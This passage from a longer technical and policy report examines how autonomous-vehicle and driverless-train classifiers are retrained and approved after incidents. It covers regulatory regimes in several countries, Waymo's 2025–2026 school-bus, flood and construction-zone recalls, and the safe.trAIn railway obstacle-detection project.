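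UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems covering an automated driving system's whole life. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN session reports, records Japan's representative explaining during the negotiations that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits software that changes often, because a fixed test can cover only situations that its designers anticipated. It also makes the result depend heavily on how well the auditors understand the company's evidence.

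The negotiators have left some questions about updates for a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" and end-to-end AI among the remaining work items, and the group's draft proposals are due by January 2029. Japan has pointed out that end-to-end systems make the cause of an accident hard to find, and wants the group to identify the problems before deciding whether such systems need separate rules.

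### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate authorisation for self-driving. The government can authorise a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for keeping it safe and legal. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than to assign blame. Their investigations could help competitors learn from one company's near miss, if the inspectors publish enough detail.

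The Act leaves most detailed requirements to later regulations, and the government has planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027. Those regulations and the conditions attached to each authorisation will determine how large a change to a classifier must be to need a new decision.

China has stricter rules on updates. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected vehicles. Manufacturers must file an update with the industry ministry before releasing it, and updates to automated driving functions generally need the ministry's approval. An update that repairs a defect also counts as a recall, so the manufacturer must file a recall plan with the market regulator. Manufacturers may not use routine updates to hide defects.

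China has also published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new vehicle types and on 1 July 2028 for all types.

### An incident on Friday and an update on Monday

Suppose the near miss with the sweeper happens on a Friday. The team relabels the clips that evening, fine-tunes the classifier on Saturday and tests it on Sunday. It then wants to send the new version to the fleet on Monday morning:

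| Rules | Permission needed before release | Release on Monday? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | None at federal level | Yes, with a defect report if the company decides there is a safety defect |
| EU and UN type approval | Only if the change affects the approval | Yes if the manufacturer can justify that it doesn't; otherwise probably not |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Depends on regulations and the terms of the authorisation | Unclear |
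| China | Filing, and generally approval for automated driving functions | Very unlikely |

Releasing the update on Monday may be a bad idea even though it is legal, because the release tests in the earlier example included two weeks in shadow mode. But the operator can restrict its routes on Friday night, and that is usually the better way to use the speed that US law allows.

The European system resembles the American one in that the manufacturer first judges whether a change affects the approval. If it wrongly concludes that the retrained classifier does not, it may release the update without anyone outside the company examining the new model. Auditors could find the mistake later in the records, but by then the cars would have been using the model on public roads.

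### Is it better to approve first?

Prior approval gives somebody without a commercial interest in the release date a chance to stop a bad update before it reaches thousands of cars, but the cars keep making the known error while they wait. Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how fast the authority works and how many faults it finds.

In the earlier release decision, the old classifier's errors with sweepers led to about 0.05 collisions a week, while the risk of a hidden fault in the new version added 0.1 collisions on average. An outside review that found half of such faults would prevent 0.05 collisions, so it would do more harm than good if it delayed the release by more than about a week. If the operator restricted its routes to avoid 80% of the sweepers, the review could take about five weeks before the harm from the delay exceeded the benefit.

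A review that finds one hidden fault in ten is worth a delay of only a day or two if routes aren't restricted. A review could easily find that few if the authority reads the company's documents but can't run the classifier on recordings of its own. But if a hidden fault would cause collisions ten times as bad as hitting a sweeper, a review that finds half of such faults would be worth a delay of about ten weeks.

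After-the-fact enforcement avoids this delay, but passengers and pedestrians may be the first people outside the company to encounter the error. It also relies on the company to recognise and report its own defects. The threat of a recall gives companies a reason to test carefully, though it may also give them a reason to describe the repair of a defect as an ordinary improvement.

A sensible compromise would let companies impose urgent restrictions immediately, require them to notify the authority of every retrained classifier, and require prior approval only for changes that could affect the most serious hazards. The authority could also keep its own secret test recordings and run each new version on them within a day or two. It would be difficult to decide which changes need prior approval, because any retraining could affect the most serious hazards.

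### What the rules don't yet say about retrained models

None of these regimes appears to limit negative flips, or to specify how much of the old version's safety record counts towards the new one or when a series of small updates adds up to a different system. A manufacturer could compare each version only with the one before it and find twenty harmless changes in a row, even though version 31 behaves very differently from the version 11 that the authority examined. A rule that every candidate must also be compared with the originally approved version would catch this and be easy to add.

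UN experts are considering two approaches to retraining. Under the first, described in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, every retrained model counts as a new version of the system and must be tested and assessed again before release under Regulation 156. Under the second, a Dutch proposal, authorities would audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, which would avoid "re-approval of model updates".

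The Dutch approach would make weekly corrections practical, and it fits a system that already relies on audits. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a bad classifier, as the testing examples showed. Audits would therefore also need to include measured results from actual updates, such as how many dangerous negative flips the company found before release and how many reached the road.

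## Waymo's school-bus, flood and construction-zone recalls

Waymo's trouble with school buses is probably the best-documented case of a fleet learning from its incidents, because the company, a school district and two federal agencies have all published dates that can be compared. An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off, and other drivers have to stop and wait. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses that were showing these signals, partly because of an update the company had made.

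### An update that made stopped cars move off

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

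The car had seen the bus and started to yield but misjudged the situation, so more labelled pictures of school buses would have done little to correct the error. The error was also a regression, because Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with this release. The older features caused it only once they received the new predictions. A change-impact analysis therefore has to include every part of the software that uses a changed output, even parts that nobody has edited.

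| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm goes back in |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the behaviour and write a correction |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to send a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule |
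| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages on all affected cars |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo's report lists 3,067 vehicles, 12 related citations and no collisions |

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, which had not led to a citation. That is fairly good detection for an error without hard braking. The correction took longer, and the last car received the hotfix 56 days after that event. All 12 citations date from those 56 days.

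The August release seems to have run on part of the fleet for about four weeks before the broad deployment, without anyone noticing the fault. A staged release could easily miss it. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars safely handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Suppose they handle 3,000 a week, 5% of the cars have the new release, and it fails in one encounter in 500. Those cars would meet 150 buses a week, and the chance of at least one failure would be about 26% in the first week and 70% over four weeks.

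Waymo's report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed, so it is unclear why they didn't reveal the fault. The test scenarios may have ended too early. The car stopped for the bus and then moved off, so a scenario that ended when the car had stopped would have counted as a pass. Another possibility is that Waymo ran the release in shadow mode in June and July, when the cars would have met few school buses because most schools were closed.

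Log replay might have worked well here. It is normally reliable only until the new software version would act differently from the old one, but in this case that first difference is the error itself. The old version stays stopped beside a school bus, and the new version plans to drive on. Engineers could have searched for every recording in which the two versions disagreed about whether to stay stopped.

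After the hotfix, the software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not say whether it corrected the predictions. If it did not, the software could still wrongly determine that a car is in the way of a public bus.

Rolling back to the software from before 20 August might have ended this behaviour sooner, but it would also have removed about two months of other changes. Waymo has not said whether it considered a rollback.

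### Why the district counted more violations than Waymo

The school district in Austin, Texas, films vehicles that pass its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. Waymo's figure of 12 covers only the citations it had linked to the fault in the August release. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's violations had a different cause, or one Waymo had not identified.

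The dates also suggest other causes. The 19 violations fall between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* traces the count back to the first week of school, about a month before Waymo deployed the release broadly. Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A few cars may have received the August release early, but it can't explain violations from before August.

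The videos from Austin show at least two kinds of behaviour. In some, according to NewsNation, the car stops briefly and then drives around the bus, which fits Waymo's explanation. In others, it passes the bus's first stop arm, halts abruptly alongside the bus and then passes the second. In these cases the car may have recognised the signals too late, which a change in priorities would not fix.

An incident in Atlanta on 22 September may have had yet another cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened investigation PE25013, describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the bus's left side. Waymo told reporters that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. A driver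 who cannot see the signals can still wait, because a stopped school bus with children beside it strongly suggests that they are on.

The Atlanta incident happened on the same day as Waymo's first known event, but the two descriptions don't quite match. Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes one that stopped. Waymo says it found its event through its own monitoring, and NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

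The company and the district also disagreed about when the hotfix had arrived. Waymo rolled it out from 5 to 17 November. On the first day, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates". There were five more violations by 14 November, and the district's lawyer concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software, so these violations are weak evidence against the hotfix. Waymo could have avoided the confusion by telling the district when the rollout would finish.

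### Violations after the hotfix

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had agreed, had a fix and planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. It believed its fixes were sufficient, and it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

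The request would have required Waymo to suspend service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. But school buses run on a timetable, so restricting hours would have kept Waymo's cars away from most of them. Waymo could also have offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at pick-up times, since the district knows where its buses stop.

The violations continued after the last car received the hotfix. Two weeks later, on 1 December, a car passed a bus that the district's police chief said had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The error therefore wasn't due to the lights having only just come on. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*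 reports that on 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, five of them after the hotfix.

Five violations after the hotfix don't prove that it failed. The eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January included about three weeks of school holidays, so there was roughly one violation per school week, compared with 1.5 before. If the earlier rate had continued, there would still have been about a 24% chance of five or fewer. The improvement looks much larger when compared with the ten days from 5 to 14 November, which also had five violations, but that count may have been high by chance. The hotfix could also have removed the August fault completely and left the other causes in place, which would fit the videos.

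### Two cars and seven buses in a car park

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said his staff did everything Waymo asked and that "another two or three violations" followed.

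Waymo later described the session as "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests it was also working on how its cars recognise the signals, although the recall report gives a different kind of error as the cause. The recordings could help a classifier distinguish one manufacturer's flashing lights from another's, but would help less with a car's decision to stay stopped in traffic while children cross and other drivers pass.

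The later violations are not a fair test of the session, because its data may not have reached the cars by then. Even Waymo's urgent hotfix in the autumn had taken weeks, and the company has not published when, or whether, the data reached the cars. The session also included only seven of the district's 519 buses.

### The remote adviser's answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a question to a remote adviser in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The adviser answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. These details come from the preliminary report in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

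Up to that point, the car had done better than the human drivers around it. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. The software stopped the car, registered uncertainty about the scene and requested help, as its designers presumably intended. The NTSB has not yet explained why the adviser gave the wrong answer. The adviser may have had a poor picture, been in a hurry, or seen other cars passing and assumed that the way was clear.

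If the adviser wrongly answers "no", the car may drive past children, whereas a wrong "yes" only makes it wait for a while behind a bus that isn't loading. Waymo could therefore have the car wait whenever the software indicates that the signals may be active, or require a second adviser to confirm a "no". A second adviser who sees the same poor picture may make the same mistake, however.

If an operator uses advisers' answers as provisional labels, a wrong answer can also enter the training data. The wrong answer in this case would train the classifier to treat a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms as having no active signals. Someone could correct the label using footage from the bus's own cameras, but only if they matched it to the car's recording.

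The investigation also covers the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for any of them, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the later violations involved an adviser. Retraining would have prevented the 12 January violation only if it had raised the car's confidence enough that it did not request an adviser's help.

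### Whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it, because the period after the remedy was much longer. If the old software had caused ten incidents a week for the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and the new software had caused three a week over the next 35 school weeks, there would have been 90 incidents before the remedy and 105 after it, despite a 70% fall in the weekly rate. The finding does show that a real problem remained after the remedy, but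 not how large it was, and NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If this is right, it is fairly strong evidence of progress in Austin. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November, so at one violation a week the district would have recorded about 20. Twenty weeks with none recorded put the upper bound on the rate at about one violation every seven weeks by the 3/n rule, provided the district filmed and fined as before.

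But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and not every school district has cameras on its buses. Waymo's first known event led to no citation, so a lack of citations doesn't show that the cars made no errors. Waymo has also not explained which change led to the improvement after March. It could have been better recognition of the lights, new instructions for remote advisers or a correction to the predictions, and other operators would learn something different from each.

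Some of the missing figures probably exist. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version each car was running during an incident, and when the cars had asked for remote help. With those answers, NHTSA could calculate a failure rate for each version and separate the remote advisers' errors from the software's.

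They would also help in assessing Waymo's comparison with human drivers. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) quotes Peña as saying the November updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers". Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but Waymo's report gives no rates.

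The district's records allow only a rough comparison between Waymo and other drivers. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the district had issued more than 7,000 citations by the time Waymo's total reached 24, so about one in 290 went to Waymo. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver over that period only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share.

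Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, compared Waymo with the people who received a citation in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second one. Individual drivers in Austin seem to have learned from a $300 fine faster than Waymo's fleet did. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, which receives the citations for a whole fleet, whereas most people drive one car. It still matters because the main argument for fleet learning is that one car's mistake should correct all the others.

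### Restricting the cars until the repair is ready

Waymo handled its two large recalls of 2026 differently. In both, it restricted where its cars could drive before it had new software:

| | School buses | Floods | Freeway construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First event in Waymo's report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Restriction | None in the report | Same day | After a review that began on 20 April, and again after 18 May |
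| Software remedy | 5–17 November 2025 | In development on 6 May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 |

The school-bus recall covers software from an 11-week period, because a particular release caused the fault. The flood and construction-zone recalls cover software going back to March 2022, which suggests that the cars had never handled these situations well enough. Waymo therefore had no earlier version to revert to, and restricting the cars was the only quick response.

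The flood recall followed a single event in San Antonio. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove in at reduced speed. That day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads where and when flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall.

Detection had worked, and Waymo could act without knowing exactly why the car kept going. But the restriction depends on accurate forecasts and maps, so a burst water main on a dry day would probably not activate it. Waymo told the trade publication TTNews that it was working on "additional software safeguards", and its report of 6 May describes the final remedy as still in development. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished it.

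The construction-zone recall does have a final remedy, but Waymo needed two attempts. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began its review the next day. A restriction within a day of the first event, like the one after the flood, would probably have prevented the other five.

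Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to wrong priorities, poor recognition or both. The measures it took after Phoenix may have helped with closures it knew about in advance, but they did not ensure that a car would stay out of a lane closed by cones. As with the school buses, the first repair seems to have addressed only one of several causes of the same behaviour.

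After the second group of events, the committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's report of 17 June did not describe a deployed remedy. According to the amended report of 2 July, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The new version is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

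Slowing down is a useful addition because it reduces harm even when recognition fails. The amended report contains no test results, so it is hard to say how often a car would still enter a closed lane. The public record also leaves out the "other events" that contributed to the second restriction.

The second freeway restriction lasted about five weeks. It protected passengers and road workers from this fault, but it also kept driverless cars from recording any new encounters with freeway construction while engineers worked on the repair. The flood remedy has the same problem, since a fleet that avoids flooded roads collects very few recordings of them.

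## Updating obstacle detection on trains

A driverless train on an open line has to recognise obstacles, as a car does. But it can respond only by whistling and braking, and its braking distance is about five times a road vehicle's (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023, *OSDaR23*). A train slowing by 1 metre per second every second needs about 556 metres to stop from 120 km/h.

Train drivers often can't see a person far enough away to stop in time. Tagiew and colleagues collected measurements in which drivers noticed a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. If the train starts braking at 240 metres, it is still travelling at about 90 km/h when it reaches the person. A detector that is as good as a driver can therefore still fail to prevent many collisions.

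False alarms cause more disruption on a railway than on a road. A car that brakes for a plastic bag delays the traffic behind it for a few seconds, whereas a train may block the line until someone has checked the track. Suppose 100 trains each run 15 hours a day with a detector that examines ten images a second. Together, the detectors examine 54 million images a day, so if one image in a million causes a false stop, the railway has 54 false stops a day. Engineers can make the detector wait until an object has appeared in several images, but at 120 km/h the train travels 33 metres during each second of waiting.

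Stopping whenever the software is in doubt can keep a train safe but also prevent it from completing its journey. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) reports on a simulated train that reads signals with a classifier. Without extra safeguards, the train had a safety score of 100%, but it stopped before the first signal that it wrongly read as "stop" and never got any further.

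### Two and a half minutes of railway

Trains also meet too few obstacles to supply much training data. Tagiew and colleagues built OSDaR23, a public data set, from recordings made in Hamburg in September 2021. Its 204,091 labels cover only 1,534 moments, or about two and a half minutes at ten moments per second. Of those labels, 73,421 mark people and 14 mark motorcycles. The team had to stage the flames and smoke. A later German data set, *RailGoerl24* (2025), shows amateur actors.

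The suggested division of OSDaR23 also puts parts of the same fire-site sequence in the training, validation and test sets, so test scores on flames may be too high.

In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, H, McD and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on OSDaR23 and tested it on British signals from 400 metres away, but it found none. They blame the data set's low image resolution, but its best cameras recorded 12-megapixel images. The signals in OSDaR23 are also all German, so the test doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of changing country.

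One way round the shortage is to learn what an empty track looks like. In *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks*, Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell railway track from everything else, using pictures of clear track and of unrelated things. Anything on the rails that doesn't look like track is then a possible obstacle. The network processes only a small patch of the image at a time, so it is less likely to classify a patch as track because of its surroundings. The method also needs a map and the train's exact position to work out where the track should be.

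This would change how engineers relabel images. A new kind of obstacle would not need its own category, and engineers would correct a false alarm by adding pictures of the harmless track that caused it. But Brucker and colleagues tested the method on 7,142 images into which they had pasted objects, because no public dataset of real obstacles existed. The method may do worse on a real branch that is the same colour as the sleepers.

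### What is in service and what is on trial

The learned classifiers that railways already use mostly help a person, who can reject a wrong answer. H and colleagues cite a survey that found more work on maintenance, scheduling and diagnostics than on interpreting the view from the cab. In track inspection, for example, lasers and cameras on ordinary trains are used to find defects. Recognising a damaged sleeper in a photograph usually requires a classifier, though measuring the distance between the rails does not.

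The US Federal Railroad Administration has approved a five-year waiver that lets railroads replace some visual inspections with automated ones, according to an opinion column in FreightWaves. People still verify the key findings. The freight railroad CSX planned to start on 1 July 2026 on more than 3,000 miles of route. An inspection classifier is easier to correct than an obstacle detector because the next train can inspect the same track again.

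Driver assistance is the other established use. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025), an engineer at Siemens, lists the company's Tram Assist, a system for trams that a driver operates on sight. If such a system misses a pedestrian, the driver may still see them.

Driverless trains are mostly still on trial wherever obstacles can easily reach the track. Rio Tinto's ore trains in Western Australia run without drivers, but on a remote private railway. For driverless trains in less restricted surroundings, Zeller's overview showed only research in 2025 and no product on sale. Siemens has fitted an obstacle detector to a train in regular service on Berlin's S-Bahn, where it records in the background without affecting the driving (shadow mode), according to Urban Transport Magazine.

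The most advanced German trial is AutomatedTrain, which Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). A Siemens regional train prepared itself for departure and drove from the depot to its first station without a driver, using onboard sensors to detect obstacles. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2026), the rail sector's digitalisation programme, reports that the project also fitted out a train from the Stuttgart S-Bahn and received about 42 million euros in federal funding.

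Siemens says the trial shows that fully automated operation is feasible on open railways. Mediafax says the trains won't enter commercial service immediately, because standards and authorisation have to come first. The trial covered only runs to and from the place where trains are parked. Starting there is sensible, because a train braking at the rate assumed above needs only 24 metres to stop from 25 km/h. The trial is much weaker evidence about a regional train at full speed.

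Copenhagen has gone further and ordered 226 GoA 4 trains for its suburban network, at a cost of around three billion euros (DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler, *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen*, 2026). The trains are not yet in service.

### The railway's older loop

Railways learned from failures across their fleets long before they had classifiers. They use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a method the US military set out in a 1985 standard. British railways often call it DRACAS, where the D stands for "data" or "defect".

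Suppose that in one month the doors on 12 trains fail to close. Staff record each failure with the train, the part and the distance it has run. Engineers group the reports, examine the parts and find that all 12 contain relays from the same batch. They replace the relays from that batch on every train, including those whose doors still work, and close the case only when the failure rate has fallen.

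The last step is worth copying. Under a strict FRACAS, Waymo's school-bus case would have stayed open after the last car received the hotfix, because the violations continued. The system also records how far each train has run, so engineers can calculate a failure rate instead of only counting complaints.

But FRACAS works best when something has visibly failed. When a detector misses a rock beside the rails, there is no broken part to examine, and if the train passes safely, nobody files a report. Even after a collision, the camera and computer may pass every workshop test, so engineers need recordings like those from self-driving cars.

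### The safe.trAIn process, with a shopping trolley

The German project safe.trAIn worked out a possible design of such a loop for the obstacle detector of a driverless regional train. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*.

The safety target for obstacle detection was to be "overall as good as driver". Zeller translates this into a 1% probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss one obstacle in 100. By the 3/n rule, an operator needs about 300 independent obstacle scenarios without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. If old results don't count for a retrained detector, every new version needs another 300 scenarios.

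If one of these trains approached a shopping trolley on the track, and the training data included no shopping trolleys, the planned process would run as follows.

The project tried a runtime monitoring method called PROWL, which stores typical features of each kind of object that the train should expect. If something on the track matches none of them, the method marks it as unknown. It found a shopping trolley in one test image. In another, it wrongly marked parts of a person in an unusual pose as unknown, though this would still be useful if it made the train brake. Zeller warns that it is hard to distinguish a real unknown object from background.

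Once the train has braked to a safe state, someone has to decide when it may continue. AutomatedTrain leaves this decision to the control centre because a person can currently restart the service more quickly and reliably than the system can, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland. The controller's decision can serve as a provisional label, with the same risk of error as a robotaxi adviser's answer.

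**Data preparation.** The pipeline stores data on which the model made bad predictions and reloads them for training. Engineers check the labels for inconsistencies, choose training examples and add artificial ones where real ones are lacking. They must also decide how to label the trolley. The detector is meant to protect people on the track, and to protect passengers from heavy obstacles such as trees, rocks and cars. The trolley is hard to classify because it is neither a person nor obviously heavy. If the team labels it harmless, the next version may learn that the train can drive through it.

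Engineers retrain the model and test it on its own. The project also examined which concepts the network relied on, to check whether its correct answers were based on relevant features. "Vehicle on rails" and "person on rails" got identical scores for the category "obstacle". Zeller takes this as a sign that the network was responding to something the two have in common, which could be the presence of an object on the track or an irrelevant feature of the pictures.

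**Simulation.** Next, engineers run the whole system in a virtual test field, first as software and then on the same type of computer the train uses. The system combines a conventional lidar detector with learned detectors for lidar and camera, so engineers have to check what happens when only one detector recognises the trolley.

The new version's first runs on real track are in shadow mode, mainly to collect data on difficult conditions. If it does well, engineers move to an operative test, where they let it control the brakes and motors in chosen scenarios. They could use a trolley placed on a test track, but 300 runs at the same trolley would not count as 300 independent tests.

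An assessor from outside the development team reviews the safety case, and the operator then releases the new version. Zeller and colleagues wanted to repeat this whole cycle often but did not know how to give the assessor all the necessary documents at the end of every round.

### What the project couldn't show

The final results are useful partly because they are modest. The project followed the method of *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which lists ways in which AI can undermine a system's safety and asks for evidence against each one. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, found suitable methods for most of the 22 concerns, including inaccurate labels and poor division of the data. They could not demonstrate a remedy for four:

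- the gap between artificial and real data;
- unreliability in unusual cases, which includes recognising that a situation is new;
- uncertainty in the model's outputs, which the project did not address;
- drift in the data after release, for which methods exist that the project had not tried on its train.

Learning from incidents depends most on these parts. If the train can't reliably recognise an unfamiliar situation, the trolley may never enter the update process. And if artificial pictures differ from real ones in some way that matters, adding a thousand artificial trolleys may teach the detector to recognise only artificial ones.

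The meaning of "obstacle" could also change while a train is in service. Zeller and Schnitzer set this concern aside because "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train", but the objects people leave on level crossings are more likely to change. The Copenhagen contract includes a maintenance plan for more than 30 years, and cities will probably acquire several new kinds of vehicle in that time.

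*Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, an outside assessment by the inspection company TÜV NORD, reports that the detector did not reach the required range of 600 metres. The safety evidence was less mature than for conventional software. The approach seemed suitable in principle, but the project had to apply it more thoroughly, especially in proving that its safeguards worked. No one had examined whether the training tools were suitable, and a fault in such a tool can end up in the detector without appearing in the program that engineers read.

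TÜV Rheinland, which also reviewed the sample safety case, says the project designed and validated its GoA 4 system in a virtual test field. The project's results therefore provide more evidence about the early stages of the process than the later ones.

### How Europe approves a change

Three European standards describe most of the evidence an assessor expects. EN 50126 covers a railway system's life from the first concept to its removal from service. EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems. EN 50716, published in 2023, sets requirements for software development and replaces separate standards for signalling and trains. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, it is the only one of the railway standards that deals with AI, and it does so only in general terms in an annex.

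Whether a change needs a full risk assessment depends on Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. The company that proposes the change first decides whether it affects safety. If so, the company uses six criteria to judge whether the change is significant. For a retrained obstacle detector, they might come out like this:

| Criterion | Retrained obstacle detector |
| --- | --- |
| Consequence of failure | A collision with a person, or a derailment |
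| Novelty | High, since no rail standard covers learned detectors in detail |
| Complexity | High, since any output may change |
| Monitoring | Partial, since a missed object may leave no trace |
| Reversibility | Good, if the old version still works with the current map |
| Earlier small changes | The company has to count them together with this one |

A company would find it difficult to call such a change insignificant. For a significant change, it has to analyse the hazards and have an independent body assess how it did so. If it decides that the change is not significant, it records its reasons and does not need the independent assessment.

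The last criterion covers a series of small updates, a case the road rules do not settle. But the company makes the initial judgement itself, as carmakers do under UN Regulation 156.

The regulation allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. The second is attractive because the system can be compared with a driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that this simplified route requires the technical system to have functions "similar" to the driver's. A detector replaces only some of those functions, and few figures had been published on how well drivers detect obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji therefore measured drivers' detection performance 711 times in controlled experiments,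 varying the speed and the obstacle's size and contrast.

Comparing a detection system with a driver is reasonable for a first approval but less suitable for an update. Suppose version 11 misses 0.4% of obstacles, version 12 misses 0.9%, and drivers miss 1%. Version 12 passes the comparison with drivers, although it misses more than twice as many obstacles as the version it replaces. An assessor should therefore also require a comparison with the previous version.

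The train itself may also need a new authorisation. The EU's rail interoperability directive requires one if the change takes certain basic characteristics outside their permitted range, if it may reduce the vehicle's overall safety, or if the technical specifications call for one. Whether a retrained detector meets the second condition is open to the same dispute as under UN Regulation 156. If a new authorisation is necessary, the authority has up to four months to decide after the application is complete, and preparing the evidence takes additional time before that.

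Britain has kept its own version of the risk-assessment method. Its regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, has yet to settle what it expects from AI, as *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail and road* shows. In the 2026 plan, the regulator promised a strategy on digital safety, with a chapter on the risks, by the end of September. It also said it would explore new ways of working in its authorisation process this year. The regulator did not specify in either commitment how much evidence a retrained detector needs.

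### Three detectors and one set of labels

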